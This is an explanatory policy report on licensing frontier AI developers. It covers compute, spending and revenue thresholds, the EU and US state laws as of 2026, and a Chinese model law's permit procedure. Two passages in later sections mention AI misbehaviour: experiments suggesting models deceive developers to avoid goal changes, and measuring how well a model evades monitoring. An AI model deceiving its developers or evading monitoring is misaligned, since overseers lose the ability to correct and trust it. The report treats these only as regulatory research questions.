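# Pre-Entry Licensing of AI Companies

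## What pre-entry licensing means and how current AI rules compare with it

Pre-entry licensing makes an activity illegal until a government has examined the applicant and given permission. Governments use it in banking, air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing. For AI, it would bar a company from developing or offering the most advanced models until an official body had checked the company, its safety practices or the models themselves. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed such a rule since 2023. The laws on advanced AI that the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed by the end of 2026 are milder and mostly require companies to publish and report information.

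### What a license does

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) traces licensing to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a license to transfer crown lands, and to a 1552 English statute that required one to run an alehouse. The essay, by a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (2013 to 2017), calls a license "an act of exclusion". The law bars everyone from an activity, and a license exempts its holder. The license also imposes duties, such as a pub landlord's responsibility for disorder on the premises, and the authority can usually revoke it.

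Several other kinds of rule look like pre-entry licensing on paper. A practical test for telling them apart is what happens if the official in charge never replies.

| Kind of rule | What the law demands | If the government never replies | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Permission to carry on an activity | The activity stays illegal | A landlord's license to sell alcohol |
| Product approval | Permission for one product | That product stays off the market | A new medicine |
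| Registration | Telling the government who one is or what one does | The business opens anyway | A British café registering with its local council, which cannot refuse |
| Notification | Telling the government about a particular event | Work continues | A doctor reporting a case of measles |
| Disclosure | Publishing information | Work continues | The ingredients list on a packet of biscuits |
| Liability | Paying for harm once it has happened | Work continues until a victim sues | The owner of a dog that bites |

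Real regimes mix these. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* that industries with licensing usually also have regular reporting to the government and safety rules that apply after entry. A regime's name is also a poor guide to its type. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to "register" with the government, but it also involves security risk assessments and inspections, so it is much more like a license than the café's form is.

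The case for a license over the rules lower in the table is mostly about timing. Fines and lawsuits come after the breach or the injury, and Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, reports that supporters of licensing fear harms from advanced AI so severe that a remedy afterwards would come too late. The Brookings essay opposes licensing because, in its author's view, radio licenses ended up protecting the companies that held them. It argues that a government can set standards and create an expert regulator to enforce them on everybody, without giving a few firms a permit that keeps rivals out.

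### Training, weights and frontier models

Where a licensing requirement could apply depends on how companies make AI models. A model starts as a large structure of random numbers. In training, a computer runs huge amounts of data through the structure and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text. The adjusted numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model.

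Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

"Frontier model" is a looser term. Anderljung and colleagues use it for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training instead. New York's law, for instance, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

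### Licensing a company or a model, at development or at deployment

A license can apply to a company or to a single model. Medicine has both kinds. A pharmacist's license covers every prescription the pharmacist fills, while each drug needs its own approval. Anderljung and colleagues mention this choice only in one line of a footnote, but it matters because it determines what the examiner assesses. To license a company, the examiner would look at things like security, staff and past conduct, and the license would also cover later models. To approve a model, the examiner would test the model itself.

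Licensing companies and approving models both leave gaps. Specific abilities of language models have sometimes improved suddenly as the models grew, so a careful company with a valid license could still train a model with abilities that neither it nor the regulator expected. Model approval would catch this if the tests were good enough. But an approval covers only the model as it was tested, and models change after release. Customers train them further on their own data and connect them to tools. Users also find new ways of prompting them. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its results considerably.

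The other choice is when to require permission. Deployment licensing lets a company train any model it likes but requires permission to release it widely. This is the more familiar arrangement, and pharmaceutical regulation follows it. Development licensing requires permission before the company trains the model.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that deployment licensing would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak the weights before release. Companies also use new models internally and have outside workers test them well before launch, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. Some developers may never sell a model, preferring to use it to produce inventions and sell those.

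When a company applies for a development license, there is no model to test yet, so the examiner can assess only the company and its plan. The requirements that Anderljung and colleagues suggest are therefore about the organization: protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. In practice, a development license would probably look a lot like a company license, even if the statute attached it to a model. They admit that approval at this stage is less common in other fields, though experimental aircraft in the United States, for example, need a special certificate before test flights. Anderljung and colleagues also worry about the burden on newcomers and suggest that governments subsidize smaller firms' compliance costs.

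Smith, an analyst at the research organization RAND, adds a stage before training, the assembly of the hardware, and uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could also combine these into a single license, granted before development starts and kept only as long as the holder meets conditions at each later stage. Or it could require a license only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. This last option would mean much less work for the regulator, but someone could steal the weights halfway through training, long before the regulator reviewed the model.

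### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered American AI policy on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The word "effort" left open whether the agency would license companies or models. The agency would also be able to revoke licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon proposed much the same.

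Later that year two members of the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. The term "licensing" did not yet have a fixed meaning. Smith's article describes it as a system in which developers "register" with a government body that then requires certain practices of them, and that wording alone does not make clear whether the body could reject anyone.

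*Frontier AI Regulation*, also from 2023, was more careful. It had 24 authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although a note warns that not every author endorsed every claim. The paper described a range of options, from voluntary certification to mandatory standards backed by fines and, at the strictest end, licensing. It considered licensing warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said licensing might well be excessive for the models of 2023. Before licensing could begin, a regulator would need safety standards, methods for testing models against them, and staff who understood the technology.

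### The law at the end of 2026

The legislatures that acted did not choose pre-entry licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares American and European approaches through June 2026. It concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

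California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is closest to the disclosure end. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. No official has to approve the framework before a developer releases a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labor in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check what the companies say about it.

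Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model reaches the Act's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for an answer. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws, though they do not require a license before entry. Providers of models above the threshold must also report serious incidents. As with any reporting rule, the authority depends on the company's own reading of what it has to report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

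Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The yearly audit is a real constraint on companies already in business, but a developer does not need to pass one before it starts operating.

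New York comes closest to a license, at least in form. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the relevant section of the statute, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the supervising office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. A developer can meet the requirement simply by filing and paying, because the section gives the office no standard to apply and no power to refuse. This is mandatory registration, and it already has an office, a form, a fee and renewal every two years. To turn it into a company license, the legislature would mainly have to add qualifications and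 the power to refuse applicants.

The penalties also fit a filing requirement better than a licensing requirement. The office can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to file. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also doesn't make a developer wait before releasing a model, since the developer can publish the required transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

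An earlier version of the bill, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final text imposes publication and reporting duties instead. Even the earlier ban would not have been a license in the strict sense if the developer judged whether a model was safe enough to release and the state intervened only afterwards.

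*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, but say it should not be the last word. They expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. This is fairly compatible with the 2023 case for licensing, which made any licensing requirement conditional on standards and reliable tests. Disclosure laws could help produce those standards and tests.

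As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three state laws licenses AI developers as companies, and the federal government's arrangements for testing models before release rest on agreements with developers, not a licensing statute. The CSIS comparison covers nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice, and licensing is not among the four measures common to all of them, which are a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The comparison leaves out most of the world, including China, which has its own filing rules for generative AI, so it does not show whether some other country licenses AI developers as companies.

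## Compute, spending and revenue thresholds that decide who needs a license

A licensing law has to define who must take the licensing examination. It does this with a coverage threshold, the amount of compute, spending or revenue above which a company or model falls under the rules. Applicants must then meet qualification criteria to receive the license. In the European Union, for example, anyone who drives a lorry heavier than 3.5 tonnes generally needs a separate driving license. The 3.5-tonne limit is a coverage threshold because it determines who has to take the test, without showing whether they can drive.

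If a coverage threshold is badly chosen, an unsafe company may fall below it and never apply for a license, so the regulator may not know that the company exists. An unsafe company that meets a weak licensing criterion has at least come to the regulator's attention. Because training without a license would be illegal, a company also has to be able to work out for itself, before it starts, whether it needs one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly argues that regulators should be able to measure any first filter easily and early. Training compute does well on both counts.

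### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that become the model weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 6 is a count of arithmetic steps. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and then in about four more operations while the computer works out how to correct it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

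A developer can estimate a model's training compute before renting any chips by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". With 20 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The EU's extra duties begin at about 16.7 trillion tokens for this model, so the developer could stay below the threshold by stopping at 16 trillion.

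An outsider can roughly estimate a training run's compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about a thousand chips would take a full year to perform 10^25 operations. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at top speed.

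The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators leave post-training out, because it usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and because developers would have had to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that post-training made up 10 to 20% of all training compute. If it makes up 20%, the total for the 15-trillion-token model rises from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is enough to cross the EU's threshold.

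A recital to the EU's AI Act takes a broad view of training compute, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text written by other models for use in training) toward the total. But many cases remain unclear, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so the same work may be done twice, and it is unclear whether both attempts should count. If a model keeps learning after release, its training compute might have no natural end. And if a company uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, it is unclear whether the next model, trained with much less compute, should also be covered. A legislature can settle all of these questions, but two legislatures might settle them differently, and the same model would then need a license in one state and not in another. Companies near the threshold would have good reason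 to choose whichever counting method kept them below it.

### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, shows how American drafters now combine compute thresholds with financial ones. The bill would license the independent verification organizations that assess the largest AI developers, not the developers themselves, but its definitions could be used almost unchanged in a statute that licenses developers.

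The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the introduced text misprints the figure). Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward that total. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, such a model. Two further categories depend on the combined finances of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

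| Category | Largest model | Gross revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as large, so one with no revenue doesn't qualify, however much it spends. Suppose an independent laboratory raises $15 billion from investors, spends all of it within three years on a model above 10^26 operations, and sells nothing. Its spending is fifteen times the threshold for a large developer and also exceeds the threshold for a "very large" one, but it is neither because it has no revenue. It would therefore not have to publish a safety framework or have a yearly outside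 audit, which the bill requires only of large developers.

The gap is narrower for a laboratory inside a profitable group, because the revenue of affiliates counts. But the definition of an affiliate oddly mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a directly owned subsidiary might not qualify.

There is a reason to have a revenue test at all. It spares university spin-offs and young companies that could not afford the paperwork, and a product with paying customers can do harm in more places. For a pre-entry license, though, revenue is a strange condition. It arrives after the product does, which is too late for a development license. A statute could close the gap by replacing "both" with "either", or by dropping revenue. California's SB 27, introduced on December 8, 2026, takes the second route. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing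 SB 27*, it would cover a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. The laboratory with no customers would be covered. (SB 27 is no licensing bill either. It would limit how much of their computing power such companies devote to building better AI.)

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Department of Commerce, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation with at least 180 days' notice. Only a new act of Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to aim for the level that best separates dangerous developers from harmless ones, and to consider inflation and "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Inflation is a good reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better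 algorithms are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

### How many models a fixed line would cover

A one-way rule makes sense if the main danger is too many applications. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there might be. They projected how much compute developers would put into training each year, divided it among individual models in the proportions seen in past data, and counted the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

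A month later, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, published a second forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It identified Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy.

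Epoch AI's figures count only notable models that involved a new pretraining run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that had to approve every released version separately would have more models to review than Epoch counts. Licensing companies instead would require far fewer approvals, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and each of them trains many models.

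The same arithmetic explains the political objection to low thresholds. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to the AI company Anthropic, for setting its compute threshold at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups. On the forecasts above, this is an exaggeration for the next couple of years, but he is right about the trend, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year.

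Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload a small agency could plan for. Whether these would still be the models that should need a license depends on how closely a model's danger tracks its training compute.

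### Compute as a measure of danger

The argument linking training compute to risk rests on evidence from scaling laws, and each step is weaker than the one before. When developers increase training compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. This is because some skills, such as finding holes in software, are as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and because people rely more heavily on better models, so failures do more harm.

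In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that the thresholds might soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They call compute "only a crude proxy" for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models should then determine what the developer has to do. They see no serious alternative to compute for making that initial selection. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning any trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the thresholds mostly exempt small firms. And they think the thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below them generally gets a weaker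 model.

This is a fairly good defense of compute as a coverage threshold, but Heim and Koessler were defending thresholds that trigger notification and testing. If such a threshold mistakenly covers a harmless model, the developer has to send a notice and run some tests. Under pre-entry licensing, the same mistake stops the developer's work until an official replies. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, as long as developers can get those that prove unnecessary lifted. A development license could meet that condition if low-risk projects could be released from it quickly. Otherwise, it would rely on compute more than they recommend.

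The claim that compute is hard to cheat has held up worst. Epoch AI explains in a 2025 article, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was probably built from its earlier model GPT-4o, with extra training that likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. A regulator counting training operations would have seen little difference between the two models. Part of the gain came from giving o1 more time to think about each question, which measures of training compute don't include.

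Distillation is a bigger problem for a licensing authority because a company could use it on purpose. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a small "student" to imitate the teacher's outputs. The student ends up much better than its own training compute would suggest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI points out that rules typically count only the student's training run, and the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention teachers either. Under a model-by-model scheme, a company could therefore get a license for one large model and use it to produce a series of small ones that need none, and these might be the versions that most customers use.

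Tools also add to what a model can do. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, a program that gives Anthropic's Claude access to files and other software and makes it much better at programming without additional training.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures relevant to these thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's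 149. Anthropic did not run all the tests under the same conditions, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from X that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If 10^26 operations were the threshold for model approval, most of the models a leading company released that year would not have needed approval.

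Anthropic itself could still be covered. Vladimir Nesov notes in the same discussion that "most" allows for the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. One such model is enough to make its maker a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. But the safety framework that the bill requires has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so its other models could fall outside it. The disclosure also suggests that the forecasts of model counts are too high. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so forecasters rely on outside estimates, and Nesov had put earlier Claude Opus models at about 3 × 10^26 before revising the guess downward.

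### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many different tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 3 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months.

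The real figure after two years could well be higher than 3 × 10^24. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer working well below the frontier would then get less than the full sixfold gain. Still, a threshold fixed in statute could keep its meaning for a decade only if the yearly gain were quite small.

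Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. The main reason to lower it is that training is becoming more efficient. One reason to raise it is that cheaper training brings smaller and poorer developers above any fixed threshold, which increases the burden on them. Experience may also show that models of a given size are less dangerous than lawmakers feared, or society may get better at defending itself, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

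Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the concern is that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the level of ability needed for that stays about the same from year to year. If the concern is surprises from models more capable than any before, the threshold should rise with the frontier, as Kumar and Manning's does. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 operations that tracks the frontier would reach 1.6 × 10^27, while training a model with the ability that takes 10^26 today would take about 3 × 10^24. The first number is more than 500 times the second. A single compute threshold therefore can't address both concerns, and the FRONTIER Act's upward-only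 rule suits only the concern about surprises.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount, rather than deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate. They point to banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms because their products change too fast to regulate one at a time.

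Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added that the compute must have cost at least $100 million. Critics had complained that as compute got cheaper, the bill would cover far more than frontier models. The threshold could also cover too little, as became apparent within weeks of the veto, when o1 and the smaller o1-mini came to public attention. O1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered it. A rule covering OpenAI as a company would have included o1-mini without anyone having to count its operations.

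They also argue that much of the risk extends beyond any one model. A company has to protect its unpublished algorithms and watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems, and it may run dozens of models together in one product. An examiner looking at a single model would see little of this. The approach suits a development license especially well, because the examiner for that license would mostly assess the company anyway.

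A developer that spends little can also be dangerous, and better algorithms undermine spending thresholds just as they undermine compute thresholds. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A small firm could then reach today's frontier while staying far below every financial threshold in the FRONTIER Act or SB 27. Distillation makes this even easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach does address the newest risks, which should appear first at the companies that spend most, and they see gathering evidence about those risks as perhaps the main task of regulation for now. The approach is much less useful once a dangerous ability is no longer new and is cheap to develop, because an entry license for the largest companies would no longer control access to it.

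Spending also needs a definition. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", so a company that pays for more safety testing moves closer to being covered. A spending threshold alone could also cover a car manufacturer that spends a billion dollars on self-driving software, which no one proposes to treat as a frontier model. Both the FRONTIER Act and SB 27 prevent this by also requiring at least one large training run, but that brings back the compute threshold and some of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

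Even so, combining compute and spending thresholds is better than using either alone. If the duties apply to the whole company, one large model is enough to bring its smaller and distilled models under the rules too. Accountants can verify spending, and startups with small budgets are unlikely to need a license, which answers most of Sacks's complaint. A licensing statute of this kind would drop the revenue test, use a modest compute threshold such as 10^25 operations to exclude companies that do other kinds of AI, and rely mainly on spending to decide who needs a license. It would still miss companies that spend little because they imitate other companies' models.

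### Capability tests as the trigger

Cheap imitators are a problem for these thresholds because compute and spending are only proxies for what a model can do. A law could instead base licensing on capability, for example by requiring a license for any model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler say capability tracks risk more closely than compute does, but they reject it as a first filter because nobody can measure it cheaply or before training.

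That is a serious defect in a development license, because the developer would learn that it needed permission to train the model only after training it. A deployment license avoids this problem, since someone can test the finished model before its release. But the legislature must also decide who has to run the tests. Requiring them of every developer would burden thousands of harmless projects, while requiring them of only some would take another threshold, which would probably be compute or spending again.

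Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute how well these results predict behavior outside the laboratory. It would be hard today to define "dangerous deception" well enough to decide whether a company is breaking the law. Defining dangerous help with weapons or hacking would be easier, because the harm is clearer.

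Kaplan's proposal of December 2026 still relies on capabilities. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well a model can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new AI systems it does, and would give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal processes. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. The proposal is for a handful of companies that already know they are at the frontier, so it doesn't need a way to find them.

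Heim and Koessler combine the measures by using compute first and capability tests second. Under a licensing system that did the same, a company above the compute or spending line would apply before training and test the model at intervals, with stricter conditions if the model crossed a capability threshold. A developer below the line would need no license to start, but could be required to stop and apply for one if its own tests, or someone else's, showed a listed ability. This requirement would reach at least some of the cheap imitators. It would also put the regulator in the awkward position of deciding on an application when the company already has the model and someone may already have copied the weights.

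## How an application is made and decided in drafted licensing schemes

A company above a coverage threshold must apply for a license, and a licensing law needs rules on what the application contains, who decides it and how long the decision may take. Most proposals for AI leave nearly all of this to a future regulator. The most complete text is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which scholars at that state research institute wrote as a suggestion to China's lawmakers. It has no legal force, but seven of its articles cover the permit process, from deciding who needs a permit to renewing one.

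### The negative list

Under Article 23 of the model law, a national AI office would keep a Negative List of products and services that need a permit, and everything else would need only a filing. China already has a negative list for foreign investment, and industries not on it are open to foreigners. The model law has no compute threshold. To draw up the AI list, the office would weigh how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it or obtained it illegally.

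With a list, applicants don't have to count operations. A company that wants to sell software for running a power grid can look up whether grid control is on it. General-purpose models are harder because they have no single use. The office would probably have to list all foundation models above some size, which would bring back the compute threshold. The criteria also mainly cover outside interference, so a model that does damage because its developer trained it badly fits them less easily.

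Article 24 bans researching, developing or providing anything on the list without a permit, and doing anything beyond the permit's scope. The permit is both a development license and a deployment license. If the office never replied, the applicant could not legally begin even its research.

### The conditions and the documents

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to develop AI that balances the load on a city's power grid, and the office has put grid control on the list. Under Article 25, the company must be a legal person established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It needs specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. Its systems for quality management, data security and ethics review must be sound. It must also have technical measures that keep the AI "safe and controllable", an emergency plan that fits the risks, and premises,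 facilities and funding that suit the work. Finally, it must meet any requirements in other laws and regulations. A foreign developer could probably apply through a Chinese subsidiary run by a Chinese citizen.

None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold, so the examiner would judge how many specialists are enough and how much funding is suitable. That lets the office require more for a grid controller than for a less dangerous product. But neither the company nor the investors whose money it needs to show suitable funding can tell beforehand whether the application will succeed.

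The listed conditions don't cover past violations, so a company with a string of fines and serious accidents could meet every condition. This is odd, because under the same draft repeated penalties are a ground for suspending and eventually revoking a permit, and the office must consider earlier offenses when it sets a fine. Read literally, the draft would let a company that had just lost its permit apply for a new one the next day. The office might treat a bad record as evidence that the applicant's management systems don't work, but Article 25 doesn't require it to consider the record.

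Under Article 26, the Shenzhen company would send a letter of application, proof of its legal status, premises and funding, evidence of its head's citizenship, and the qualifications of its specialists. It would also describe its management systems and how it carries them out. The technical part consists of a catalog of its documentation, daily summary records of its safety measures, and security assessment reports.

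The technical part is a problem for anyone applying to develop something new, because it requires daily records from a running system and the company may not start research without the permit. An established firm could perhaps send records from an earlier product, but a startup would have none. The drafters seem to have written the list for finished products and then used it for development permits too. A workable version would probably require information about plans and staff before development, and records and test results before release.

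### The decision and what follows it

Once the application arrives, the office has 10 working days for a preliminary review. If papers are missing, the office can ask for them, and if the applicant fails to supply them without a good reason, it treats the application as withdrawn. If the papers are complete, the office has 45 days from accepting the application to grant or refuse the permit. The head of the office can approve one extension of 10 days. A refused applicant receives written reasons. The draft provides no appeal process of its own, but general Chinese administrative law lets a refused applicant sue.

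A complete application should therefore take about ten weeks at most, if the longer periods are in calendar days. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. The ban on unlicensed work would presumably continue, and the applicant would bear any losses from the delay, whereas some licensing laws treat an official's silence as consent.

The ten weeks may also be optimistic for a grid controller, because AI that could affect national security needs a separate security review under Article 52, and the draft does not say how many days that review may take. The permit procedure is a review of documents, and Article 27 does not require anyone to test the AI, inspect the premises or interview the specialists. Ten weeks is long enough to read a file, but the office might well need more time or more staff if it also had to test a finished system thoroughly.

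Each permit has a duration and a scope, and Article 29 lets the holder apply for renewal six months before the permit expires. The holder must reapply to go beyond the permit's scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. This covers models that change after approval, but a company that improves its product every month could have to apply every month, with each application taking up to ten weeks. In practice the company would be the first to judge whether an improvement had changed the risks, and it would have a strong incentive to conclude that the risks were the same.

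Under Article 63, a company that works without a permit must stop and can be fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. (The article mistakenly cites Article 32 instead of Article 24, apparently because of renumbering.) The maximum fine is 400 million yuan for a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, but zero for a new laboratory with no sales. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test has the same weakness.

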